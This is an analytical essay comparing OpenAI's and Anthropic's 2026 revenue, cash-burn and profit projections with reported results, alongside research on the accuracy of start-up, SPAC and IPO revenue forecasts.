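OpenAI's revenue for 2026 will be about $5 billion higher than it projected in February, but the company will also burn about $20 billion more cash than it projected. Anthropic, by contrast, began generating cash at least a year earlier than it had told investors it would. Both companies sold more than they had planned, so nobody could have predicted either cash result from the revenue errors alone.

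### Why profit is harder to project than revenue

Profit is revenue minus costs, and it is usually small compared with either. Suppose a company projects revenue of 100 and has fixed costs of 90, for a profit of 10. If revenue falls 20% short, to 80, the company loses 10. If revenue is 20% above plan, profit triples to 30. Even if revenue matches the projection, a 10% cost overrun cuts the profit to 1.

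A revenue shortfall reduces profit less when some costs fall with sales. If half of the 90 in costs varies with revenue, costs drop to 81 when revenue drops to 80, and the company loses only 1.

Errors in revenue and costs also combine. If the revenue error has a standard deviation of 15, the cost error has one of 9 and the two are independent, the standard deviation of profit is

√(15² + 9²) ≈ 17.5.

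That is larger than the projected profit, and with normally distributed errors the company has about a 28% chance of a loss. If revenue and costs tend to rise and fall together, their errors partly cancel. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors reduces the standard deviation to about 13. For AI developers, the errors cancel mostly when demand is strong and they buy extra computing capacity to serve it. When demand is weak, the contracts they signed earlier keep their costs high.

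The log error does not work for cash flow, but a scorer can split a cash projection into revenue and spending, which are always positive, and score each separately.

### OpenAI's cash burn

OpenAI burned about $8 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news item based on reporting by The Information. Investor documents from late 2025 had put the figure at about $9 billion. In September 2025, OpenAI reportedly projected that it would burn about $17 billion in 2026, and in February 2026 it reportedly raised that projection to $25 billion. By December it expected $45 billion, according to people familiar with its finances cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). OpenAI had once projected that amount for 2028, according to *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026* (Pritchard, 2026).

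| Projection for 2026 made in | Revenue | Cash burn | Implied spending | Log error of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about $30 billion | about $17 billion | $47 billion | +0.53 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $25 billion | $55 billion | +0.37 |
| December 2026, used as the result | $35 billion | $45 billion | $80 billion | – |

Revenue plus cash burn gives an estimate of OpenAI's spending. It is approximate because customers may pay before or after OpenAI books the revenue. By this estimate, 2026 spending was about 70% above the September 2025 plan and 45% above the February 2026 plan, which was made after the year had begun. OpenAI's revenue projections for the same year were too low by only about 17%.

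Serving more customers than expected explains little of the extra $25 billion outflow since February. In 2025, OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running models for users, was about 57% of its revenue. At that rate, $5 billion of extra sales would have added about $3 billion of cost. Yang attributes most of the outflow to large computing contracts and hardware development, including a custom chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device. These were largely OpenAI's own decisions, which suggests the February projection failed both because OpenAI changed its plans and because costs were hard to foresee.

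Early results did not point to such a high cash burn. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $15 billion at an annual rate, which is below even the oldest projection in the table. If the December figure is right, it will have burned more than $41 billion in the other three quarters. Its operating margin was about −122% in the first quarter, according to figures from The Information relayed by the newsletter Augment Pulse. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the third quarter, or −135% of revenue. Revenue grew by about 75% between the two quarters, but losses grew faster.

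OpenAI's longer-term projections of cash burn have also risen steeply. In September 2025 it reportedly expected to burn $115 billion from 2025 through 2029. In February 2026 it added $111 billion to its forecast, The Decoder reported. A July 2026 presentation put cash burn for 2026 through 2030 at $278 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*, which draws on the Financial Times.

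These totals cover different years. Removing 2025 from the $115 billion leaves about $107 billion for 2026 through 2029. At the time, OpenAI expected to be profitable by 2030, so including that year should have added little or nothing to the total. Over similar years, the projected burn has therefore grown to about 2.6 times the earlier figure in less than a year.

The July presentation projected $840 billion of revenue over the five years and about $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI was planning to spend more on these than it expected to earn, before paying its staff.

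OpenAI's projected date for becoming profitable has changed less than the projected cost of getting there. In 2024 it reportedly expected its first profit in 2029. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that the company expected positive cash flow in 2029, and by that autumn investor documents projected meaningful profits by 2030. If OpenAI burns $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, the total burn in the plan investors saw in July leaves $193 billion for 2028 through 2030, or about $64 billion a year. To be profitable in 2030, OpenAI would then need either very heavy burn in 2028 and 2029 or a better plan than the July one.

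### Anthropic's early profit

According to press reports, Anthropic told investors in 2025 that it would stop burning cash in 2027 and break even in 2028. In the first half of 2026 it already had adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion. Tully reported that its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash and that it spent $482 million on property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion.

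Anthropic's computing costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and acknowledged in its prospectus that it had underestimated its needs. When sales rose 14-fold, it could not add capacity as fast. Part of the early profit therefore came from a shortage of computing, and Anthropic's profit projection was too pessimistic for the same reason its revenue projection was too low.

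Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, but its operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion, so an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes the company's explanation, which was mainly that it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and recorded $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Short-term capacity costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts.

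Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. That is about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue, but slightly more than the entire operating loss. In May, Anthropic had reportedly expected its first operating profit in the second quarter, and it made one. But that was weak evidence that the next quarter would also be profitable, because a modest change in prices or in the cost of rented computers could reverse the result.

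### Adjusted and reported results

The same period can show a profit, a small loss or a very large loss, depending on which costs are included. The table gives the main versions of the result in billions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating result | +1.62 | +2.46 | about −8 |
| Operating result under accounting rules | −0.69 | −0.57 | −20.9 |
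| Change in value of convertible instruments | −72.4 | −21.9 | −41.5 |
| Net result | −80.7 | −23.3 | −38.5 |
| Cash flow | +3.45 | +2.6 | about −8 |

The largest losses come from instruments that investors can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a convertible note that will turn into a fixed number of shares, worth $1 billion when the loan is made. If the share price triples before the conversion, the company owes the investor shares worth $3 billion. Accounting rules may require it to record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid nothing and its business may be doing very well. These charges end when the note converts and the debt disappears.

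Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 therefore came mostly from its rising valuation. Mowshowitz dismissed the loss, arguing that the notes had in effect already converted. The charge does reflect a real cost to earlier shareholders, who must share the company with noteholders who paid much less than the current price. But it doesn't help score a projection of operating profit, and it would have been a gain if the valuation had fallen.

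Anthropic's adjusted profit for the third quarter excluded $3.0 billion of costs, mostly the donation charges and pay in shares. Including those costs turns the profit into an operating loss. The change in value of the convertible instruments added $21.9 billion of losses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), and smaller items brought the net loss to $23.3 billion.

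OpenAI's 2025 accounts follow the same pattern. Before OpenAI became a for-profit corporation that year, its investors held convertible interests, which accounting rules treated as debts that grew with its valuation. The resulting losses were about $41.5 billion, according to 赵 (2026), *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, a Chinese summary of the Financial Times' reporting on the audited accounts. The total loss was $60.4 billion, of which about $22 billion was attributed to holders of minority interests and $38.5 billion to the company.

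Even without the revaluation, OpenAI's operating loss was $20.9 billion, more than twice its cash burn. People familiar with the accounts told the Financial Times that the loss was about $8 billion after excluding stock-based pay, computing credits from Microsoft and other non-cash items. The credits saved cash in 2025, but OpenAI will have to pay cash for the same computing once they run out. The $8 billion figure and Anthropic's figure exclude different costs, so the first row of the table is only a rough comparison.

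### How much computing the companies have committed to buy

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $518 billion to more than $900 billion. They differ mostly because the documents have different dates and count different types of contract.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | six partners, from a confidential draft reported in September 2026 | KSL |
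| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of contracts plus an estimate for capacity starting in 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | seven service contracts and equipment leases in the October prospectus | Tully |
| up to $750 billion | at least $475 billion of cloud purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
| roughly $800 billion | a reader's total from the October prospectus | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | the company's own total on 2 November | Rijo |
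| $900.9 billion | the company's own total on 10 November | EconoTimes |

The October prospectus left the overall total blank, so journalists added up the parts. Global Data Center Hub lists $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by the end of June, plus about $245 billion from agreements made or amended after June. Some of the prospectus's measures overlap, so adding them all would count some contracts twice. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also included an estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic left out of its table of commitments.

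A non-cancellable commitment must be paid whether or not the company uses the capacity. By Tully's count, such commitments make up 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, puts the share in the September draft at about 80% of $518 billion. Contracts with Elon Musk's companies, which Anthropic can largely cancel on 90 days' notice, may account for part of the difference. They grew from up to $84.5 billion in the draft to up to $120.5 billion in the October prospectus. Of the November total of $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion came from arrangements that Anthropic could end or that depended on conditions not yet met, leaving about 76% firmly committed.

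EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the payment schedule for the latest total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. After the first year, payments through 2030 average about $117 billion a year. In 2025, Anthropic projected revenue of only $70 billion for 2028, so these contracts depend on a much higher forecast than investors saw then.

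OpenAI's totals are less precise because its draft prospectus is still confidential. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had given a figure of about $600 billion for AI infrastructure by 2030 in a message to investors. The December report put the expected cost of its computing agreements through 2030 at about $750 billion. The $856 billion in the July presentation is a forecast of total spending on computing and infrastructure, which may include purchases OpenAI has not yet contracted for. Outsiders cannot tell how much of either figure OpenAI could cancel.

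### How a revenue error becomes a cash error

Anthropic must pay its suppliers $70.7 billion in the year after September, but many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found that customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services as of June 2026. That is about 15% of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers in that year.

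At the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue would fall slightly short of the contracted bill and leave nothing for salaries. Sales are likely to grow, but the company's margin depends heavily on how fast they grow. The contracted bill would take 86% of revenue if revenue matches Cape Fear Advisors' lower estimate of $82 billion, and 37% if it matches the higher estimate of $193 billion.

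According to Dina, OpenAI expects revenue of about $105 billion and a cash burn of $40 billion in 2027, which implies spending of $145 billion. If revenue falls 20% short and spending stays fixed, the burn rises by $21 billion to $61 billion. If OpenAI can save 57 cents for every dollar of lost sales, in line with its 2025 cost of revenue, the burn rises to about $49 billion. Commitments to pay for capacity even if it goes unused push the burn towards $61 billion.

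A larger miss is possible. If OpenAI's run rate stayed at November's $50 billion throughout 2027, the company would burn about $64 billion with the same savings and $95 billion with none. It had more than $100 billion of cash at the end of September, so fixed spending could use up most of that in one year. Managers would probably cut spending before then, but only where contracts allowed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, so that it can meet its obligations even if demand is weaker than expected. If the company's probabilities are well calibrated, revenue would still fall below that level about one time in ten. He also said this before Anthropic signed most of its current contracts. Its minimum purchase commitments alone rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6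 billion six months later.

Developers have good commercial reasons to commit early. Capacity is cheaper under long contracts, as the third quarter showed, and a developer without enough of it loses customers to rivals. The timing of payments also offers some protection. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. A late data centre would therefore postpone part of the bill, along with any revenue that the capacity was supposed to support.

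### Checking a claim that a developer is profitable

A reader should first ask whether the excluded costs will recur. Anthropic left out about $2.3 billion of costs in the first half of 2026 (14% of revenue) and $3.0 billion in the third quarter (18%). Pay in shares recurs every quarter. The donation charges may be less regular, which a reader can check by comparing several quarters.

Training costs make a larger difference. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, which left $13.9 billion of its revenue before research and other expenses. Kahn put computing and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion. That figure probably includes other research costs such as salaries, since Global Data Center Hub found only $8.9 billion of computing and infrastructure expense in total. Either way, Anthropic's operating loss of $693 million is compatible with a large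 profit on each customer.

OpenAI would have lost money in 2025 even without its spending on research and development. That spending made up $19.2 billion of its $34.0 billion in total costs, and the remaining $14.8 billion still exceeded revenue by about $1.7 billion. Leaving out training costs can be reasonable when checking whether an existing model earns enough to cover the cost of running it. For the company as a whole, training is closer to an ongoing expense, because a developer that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated model.

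Finally, today's profit leaves out the cost of contracts that have not begun. Anthropic's $321.4 billion of unstarted leases begin between 2026 and 2028, and most of their cost will appear in later results. One of them, which Cape Fear Advisors found in a supplier's filing, is a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts of capacity at a Kentucky site, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. The final cost of some contracts is also uncertain. Certain 20-year power arrangements pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap, and the company's stated total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that it expects to pay under agreements with no fixed dollar amount.

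Positive free cash flow can also overstate how much cash a business produces. Under US accounting rules, repayments on some equipment leases count as financing, so free cash flow leaves them out. As Anthropic leases more of its own chips, readers will have to subtract those repayments to see how much cash the business produces.

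## How accurate start-up revenue forecasts have been

Nobody can check OpenAI's and Anthropic's projections for 2028 until early 2029, so evidence on the accuracy of multi-year forecasts has to come from other companies. Researchers have compiled data sets of forecasts from start-ups funded by venture capital firms and from companies that went public by merging with a SPAC. In most of these data sets, revenue one year after the forecast was somewhat below the predicted amount on average, though many companies beat their forecasts. Revenue three to five years after the forecast usually fell far short.

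Most researchers report how far the forecast exceeded the result, as a percentage of the result. If a forecast was 22% too high, revenue was 1 ÷ 1.22, or 82%, of the forecast, and the log error was −ln(1.22) = −0.20. Converting an average percentage this way gives only a rough average log error, because a few huge misses can dominate the average percentage.

### Cautious forecasts for next year, optimistic ones for year five

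*Biases in multi-year management financial forecasts* (Armstrong, Davila and colleagues, 2007) examined venture-backed private US companies whose managers had forecast revenue, expenses and profit one to five years ahead. Revenue forecasts were slightly too low for the next year and far too high for the fifth. The forecasts came from VentureOne, a database of companies looking for venture capital, according to IESE Insight's *Profiting from prediction bias*, a summary from one author's business school.

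Managers also underestimated next year's expenses, and by more than they underestimated revenue, so their profit forecasts were too high at every horizon, by an average of 35% at one year, 67% at three years and 122% at five. OpenAI's 2026 results look similar over the short term, since its spending exceeded the plan by much more than its revenue did.

The errors depended heavily on how easily outsiders could value a company's assets. The paper compared retailers, whose goods have market prices, with biotechnology companies, whose value lies mostly in patents and research.

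| Revenue forecasts | One year ahead | Log error | Five years ahead | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 41% too low | +0.53 | 3% too high | −0.03 |
| Biotechnology | 49% too high | −0.40 | 305% too high | −1.40 |

The retailers' five-year forecasts look accurate only because their first-year forecasts were much too low. Between the first year and the fifth, the retailers' log error fell by 0.56, or 0.14 a year, and the biotechnology companies' fell by 0.25 a year. If similar companies supplied the forecasts at both horizons, both groups expected faster growth than they achieved.

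An AI developer is like a biotechnology company in that much of its value lies in research, trained models and the skills of its staff. But OpenAI and Anthropic have billions of dollars in sales that investors can check, while a young biotechnology company may have nothing to sell yet. The errors in biotechnology forecasts are therefore more useful as a bad case for AI developers than as a prediction of how far off their forecasts will be.

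Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the forecasts were partly strategic. Forecasting low expenses for the next year makes a company appear to burn little cash, while forecasting modest revenue makes the plan look prudent and shows a need for new capital. High profits forecast for year five make the company more attractive in later funding rounds. The bias was largest where investors would have found it hardest to detect, as one would expect if managers exaggerated on purpose.

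Honest mistakes could produce the same pattern, since a biotechnology manager has less information to base a forecast on than a retailer does, and so more room for wishful thinking. In February 2026, OpenAI left its revenue forecast for that year unchanged and raised its forecast for 2030 by about 40%, which is compatible with either explanation.

*Biases in Management Forecasts of Venture-Backed Start-Ups* (Sievers and Mokwa, 2012) examined German start-ups' forecasts using the due diligence documents that venture capital firms assemble before deciding whether to invest. Entrepreneurs greatly overestimated revenue and expenses at every horizon from one to five years. They underestimated profit for the first year and overestimated it for all later years. In an earlier summary of the work, Sievers stated that the German data showed no strategic understatement of next year's revenue, unlike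 the data in previous research.

Teams with a management background overestimated by more than other teams. Errors were smaller when outsiders could verify the assets and when the lead investor was a corporation. The finding about corporate investors may apply to AI developers, whose investors include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, although those companies also profit from selling the developers computing capacity.

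A five-year forecast often can't be compared with actual revenue, because the company has failed, merged or stopped sharing its accounts. Researchers can instead compare the forecast with a projection based on the past accounts of many companies. Sievers and Mokwa measured bias against both actual results and such projections, and reached the same main conclusions.

### Forecasts that companies send to their investors

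*The sandwich game* (Collewaert, Vanacker and colleagues, 2021) covers 320 revenue forecasts from 82 companies in the portfolio of a large European venture capital firm. Each company sent the firm a forecast at the start of the year, and the firm neither negotiated nor published it. About 68% of the forecasts were too high. UNSW's summary of the study, *How investors and entrepreneurs can play an accurate forecasting game* (2021), puts the typical overestimate at about 22%.

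The researchers measured bias as

b = (forecast − actual) ÷ (forecast + actual),

which lies between −1 and +1. The log error is then ln((1 − b) ÷ (1 + b)). The average b was 0.10, which gives a log error of −0.20, and its standard deviation was 0.23, which corresponds to a spread of about 0.46 in log errors. An ordinary percentage would have been useless here. Measured against actual revenue, the average overestimate was 605%, because one company had forecast more than 1,400 times what it earned.

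Hired chief executives overestimated revenue by about 27% and founders by about 15%. The researchers attribute this to founders identifying more closely with the company and worrying more about losing investors' trust. In a second sample, of 148 forecasts from 51 companies funded by a firm in another country, the difference was in the same direction but less than half as large. Founders run both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a small reason to expect these companies' forecasts to be less exaggerated.

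Several researchers, including Gavin Cassar, have linked entrepreneurs' optimism to errors of judgement. Collewaert and colleagues argue that entrepreneurs also inflate forecasts deliberately to manage their image. One entrepreneur they interviewed called a revenue forecast of 8 million "an engineered number" and was sure that a forecast of 3 million would have brought in no money. Forecasts for the year in which the firm first invested were about 38% too high, well above the overall average. This also suggests that raising money inflates forecasts.

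Exaggeration seems to have helped these companies little once they had the investment. The venture capital firm gave worse risk ratings to companies whose forecasts proved too high, and the researchers found no evidence that inflated forecasts helped a company raise its next round. OpenAI and Anthropic go back to the same investors repeatedly, so they have some reason to make credible forecasts, but mostly for results that investors will see before the next round.

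### Projections made in SPAC mergers

SPAC mergers are one of the few sources of long-range projections that can be compared with later public results. Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues studied mergers between 2004 and 2021 in *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*. They found that 80% of the companies gave at least one financial projection and that the average projection reached nearly four years ahead. Companies met or beat only 35% of the revenue projections that had come due.

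Companies were much less likely to meet their projections for later years. According to the online appendix of *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, they met 42% of 102 projections for one year ahead, 21% of 39 for two years ahead and one of ten for three years ahead. They missed the only four-year projection that had come due.

Large misses were also mostly shortfalls. Across all 152 projections, revenue was typically 4% below the projected figure, and just over half of the results were within 10% of it. But 16% of the results were less than half the projected figure, while only about 10% were more than 10% above it. A range that extends equally far above and below a company's plan would therefore go too high and not low enough.

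Companies that projected the fastest growth did worst against their projections. The quarter of companies that projected the slowest growth met 47% of their projections, with a median miss of 1%. The quarter that projected the fastest growth met 18%, with a median miss of 20%, and 40% of their results were less than half the projected figure. The median company planned to grow by 24% in its first year. OpenAI planned to grow by 130% in 2026, so the group that projected the fastest growth is probably the closer comparison.

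SPAC companies projected that their growth would hardly slow, from an average of 123% in the first year to 116% in the fifth. In a group of newly listed companies weighted to resemble them, actual growth averaged 61% in the first year and 6% in the fifth. Over all horizons, the SPAC companies' projected growth averaged 116% a year, about three times the actual growth of companies that had held initial public offerings (41%) or of similar listed companies (36%).

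Projections for businesses with no sales were the least realistic. The 33 companies with no revenue at the time of the merger that made five-year projections forecast average revenue of about $2.1 billion in the fifth year. Newly listed companies that also started with no revenue had average revenue of $43 million in their fifth year, and median revenue of $1 million. The electric van maker Arrival told investors its revenue would grow from nothing to $14 billion in three years, then withdrew its long-term forecasts eight months after its merger, according to ProgramBusiness' *SPACs Are Missing Revenue and Earnings Targets* (2022), a repost of a *Wall Street Journal* analysis.

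Most of OpenAI's sales are nothing like Arrival's, but its advertising business is more similar. That business had barely started when OpenAI projected $102 billion from it in 2030.

After their mergers, SPAC companies mostly stopped making long forecasts. Only 38% gave any guidance in the following year, and that guidance extended just over seven months ahead on average. Blankespoor and colleagues infer that the long projections had more to do with the SPAC setting than with the companies.

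### What followed aggressive forecasts

Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023), in *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, examined 480 SPAC mergers announced between 2010 and mid-2022, excluding biotechnology companies. They could compare 231 companies' forecasts with actual revenue in the first financial year after the merger. The median forecast was 5% too high, and the middle half ranged from 5% too low to 35% too high (log errors of +0.06 to −0.30). The average forecast was 119% too high because of a few extreme cases, so the average makes the typical forecast look much less accurate than it was.

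The authors then sorted the companies by projected annual growth. In the five days around the merger announcement, shares beat the market by an average of 7.8% in the quarter of companies with the highest projections and 1.4% in the quarter with the lowest. Small investors bought more when the forecasts were higher, but the authors found no consistent response from institutions.

In the year after the merger, the most ambitious companies' shares did 61 percentage points worse than those of similar companies, and the least ambitious companies' shares did 19 points worse. Investors filed class actions against 28% of the most ambitious companies and 9% of the least ambitious, alleging false or misleading statements. An earlier study of 142 mergers, *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and George, 2021), found that the companies with the highest projected growth had the worst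 share returns over two years.

The link between projected growth and forecast error may partly reflect companies' immaturity. The most ambitious companies were seven years old on average and had $34 million in revenue, compared with 24 years and $720 million for the least ambitious. That link weakened when the authors took past revenue into account. By their formula, OpenAI's plan to go from $30 billion in 2026 to $284 billion in 2030 amounts to growth of 57% a year. That is above the sample's median of 39% but below the 83% needed to enter the top quarter, and OpenAI has far more revenue than a typical company in that quarter.

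Companies that choose an ordinary initial public offering also make forecasts, but in the slides for their roadshow, the presentations they give to investors before the offering. Alhusaini, Blankespoor and colleagues (2025), in *Finding an Alternative Path*, collected slides from 942 roadshows between 2011 and 2020. More than a third contained financial targets, mostly for profit margins or expenses as a share of revenue, and usually for an unspecified future date.

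About a third of the companies with a revenue growth target later exceeded it, depending on when the researchers checked. Only 3% to 8% exceeded their operating margin target, and only 13% reached even the low end of it in any year after listing. Targets for gross margin, which excludes research and administration costs, were close to unbiased. Companies therefore seem to have underestimated how much they would keep spending on research, sales and staff. A similar error would matter a lot at AI developers, where research is one of the largest costs.

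### Ranges that are too narrow

The forecasts discussed so far are mostly single numbers, which don't show how confident the managers were. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) also asked managers for ranges. They surveyed 6,594 US businesses in ten rounds between 2019 and 2024, working with a payments company that could see the businesses' actual sales through its system. The managers made 18,060 forecasts of their sales over the next three months, and most could earn a reward for coming within 10% of the result. Only 18% of the forecasts were that close, and all the forecasts together were about 16% too high on average.

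In the later rounds, managers also gave a lowest, a middle and a highest outcome, sometimes with two more in between, and assigned each a probability. The variance of these stated distributions was about half the variance of actual results. About 39% of results fell outside the range the managers gave.

If the true variance is twice the stated one, a range must be √2, or about 1.4, times as wide to contain the result as often as claimed. Without that correction, a range that a manager believed had an 80% chance of containing the result would contain it only about 64% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors and no bias. The paper also puts the stated standard deviation at about half the actual one, which would mean doubling the range. The two estimates differ somewhat, so widening the range by a factor between 1.4 and 2 is reasonable.

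Overconfidence also affects plans for bad outcomes. If Anthropic's managers assumed half the true variance, revenue would fall below the low-growth case in their plans about 18% of the time, not 10%.

Bloom and colleagues tested four ways to improve forecasts in randomised experiments. The highest reward, $400, cut average optimism by about three quarters, so managers could probably control some of it. But each additional $100 raised the share of accurate forecasts by only 0.9 percentage points. Showing managers their recent sales helped slightly, while training and thinking through different scenarios had no measurable effect. None of the improvements lasted into later rounds.

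Some businesses were persistently too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Among those that made at least eight forecasts, these differences accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. A company's past errors are therefore useful for correcting its next forecast.

These businesses are very different from AI developers. The median business had two employees and $72,000 in annual revenue, and owners usually made the forecasts. Bloom and colleagues cite an Atlanta Federal Reserve survey in which 45% of firms with at least 500 employees had professional sales forecasters, compared with 7% of firms with fewer than ten. Earlier studies of large firms found smaller errors but still found moderate overconfidence.

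### Which companies get into the data

In most of these collections, companies chose whether to supply a forecast. Dambra and colleagues point out that companies chose whether to merge with a SPAC, whether to publish revenue forecasts and how many years to cover, so their results cannot separate the effect of an aggressive forecast from the effect of being the kind of company that makes one. Collewaert and colleagues largely avoided this problem because the investor required a forecast from every company in its portfolio.

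Data on US venture funding depend largely on what companies and investors report. *How well do venture capital databases reflect actual investments?* (Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg, 2002) compared contracts from 143 financings with the records in VentureOne and a rival database. The databases left out about 15% of the financing rounds, but the rounds that VentureOne included showed no significant bias. That is reassuring about the companies Armstrong and colleagues studied, but the paper did not test whether the companies that supplied forecasts were typical.

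Companies that fail drop out of the data, and the worst forecasters probably drop out first. *The Relevance of Biases in Management Forecasts for Failure Prediction* (Mokwa and Sievers, 2012), a companion study, found that estimates of forecast bias made before an investment helped predict which German start-ups would fail. A company with no revenue has no log error, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the average covers only survivors and makes forecasts look more accurate than they were.

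Even more of the long forecasts could not be checked because the years they covered had not yet ended. Blankespoor and colleagues had more than 700 yearly growth projections to compare with other companies' results, but only 152 revenue projections were for years that had already ended. Many of the rest came from the boom of 2020 and 2021, when speculative companies could easily go public.

For OpenAI and Anthropic the selection works in the opposite direction, since people study their old forecasts because the companies have grown so much.

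### Whether companies with billions in sales belong with start-ups

OpenAI and Anthropic are much larger than the companies in these studies. Non-healthcare companies that listed through a SPAC in 2021 had median revenue of $11.1 million, according to PitchBook's *SPACs at VC's Gate* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 revenue was nearly 1,200 times that.

Larger size seems to reduce forecasting bias. In both of Collewaert and colleagues' samples, companies with more assets overestimated revenue by less. The average company in the larger sample had €4.9 million in assets. Extending that sample's trend to a company with 10,000 times as much would give a forecast about 6% too low, close to the error in OpenAI's year-ahead projections. But the trend is based on small companies, and the data don't show whether it holds for one that large.

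The two times OpenAI beat its year-ahead revenue projections are also weaker evidence of special skill than they appear. A company with a 42% chance of meeting each one-year projection, the rate in the SPAC sample, would meet two in a row about 18% of the time if the results were independent, and more often during a boom.

Large companies also have a poor record at longer horizons. *Managers' Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings* found that forecasts issued by managers of listed companies between 2001 and 2009 were "exceedingly optimistic" compared with actual growth, although the average forecast was only 15%. Earnings are harder to predict than revenue, so the size of the error does not apply directly to revenue forecasts. But the results show that managers were too optimistic about long-term growth even when they had an established business and a finance department.

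Size is therefore a good reason to expect AI developers to forecast revenue more accurately than start-ups one year ahead. It is a much weaker reason to expect this five years ahead, because much of the revenue by then has to come from new products.

### Errors by horizon

The SPAC researchers' published success rates allow a rough estimate of the typical error two and three years ahead. If log errors follow a normal distribution with a spread of 0.46, as in Collewaert and colleagues' larger sample, the 21% success rate at two years implies a typical log error of −0.37, and the 10% rate at three years implies −0.59. The spread probably grows with the horizon, which would make the typical errors larger. The three-year estimate is especially uncertain because one success in ten is compatible with almost any true rate up to about 45%.

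| Horizon | Typical log error | Revenue as a share of the forecast | Forecasts met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | −0.16 | 85% | – | Bloom and colleagues: 18,060 forecasts, mostly by very small firms |
| One year | −0.20 to −0.05 | 82% to 96% | 32% to 42% | Collewaert and colleagues; Dambra and colleagues; Blankespoor and colleagues |
| Two years | about −0.37 | about 69% | 21% | estimate from 39 SPAC projections |
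| Three years | about −0.59 | about 55% | 10% | estimate from 10 SPAC projections |
| Five years | −1.40 to −0.03 | 25% to 97% | – | IESE Insight: biotechnology and retail averages |

The one-year row leaves out Armstrong and colleagues' finding that forecasts were slightly too low, so a forecaster could reasonably start from an error of zero for a large company with steady sales. For a typical start-up, a log error of −0.20 with a spread of 0.46 gives an 80% range from about 45% to 148% of the forecast. An AI developer's range should probably be narrower than this one year ahead. It should be wider five years ahead, because the averages for just two industries differ by a factor of about four.

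## How often companies have grown as fast as AI developers plan to

In the past 75 years, no US public company of similar starting size has grown as fast over five years as OpenAI plans to. But Anthropic's growth in 2026 is also unprecedented in the historical record, so that record is a weaker guide to AI developers' growth than its length suggests.

The start-up studies compared results with forecasts. Another kind of base rate is the share of companies of a given size that achieved a given growth rate, whatever they had forecast. It covers large companies, which are scarce in the start-up studies, but most large companies never tried to grow quickly. A supermarket chain that planned to grow by 5% a year, and did, still counts as failing to double its sales every year. A company with good reasons for a bold plan should therefore have better odds than this base rate implies.

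### OpenAI's plan and 75 years of company data

Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, applied this method to a revenue plan that OpenAI made in 2025. The authors, who work for Morgan Stanley's investment management business, began by turning the plan into an annual growth rate. OpenAI had sales of $3.7 billion in 2024 and projected $145 billion for 2029. The compound annual growth rate is

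(145 ÷ 3.7)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 108%,

so OpenAI would have to more than double its sales every year for five years.

The reference class includes every five-year period between 1950 and 2024 in which a US public company, in any industry, had starting sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars. It contains 18,897 periods from 2,229 companies. Growth averaged 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6%, and no company reached 108%.

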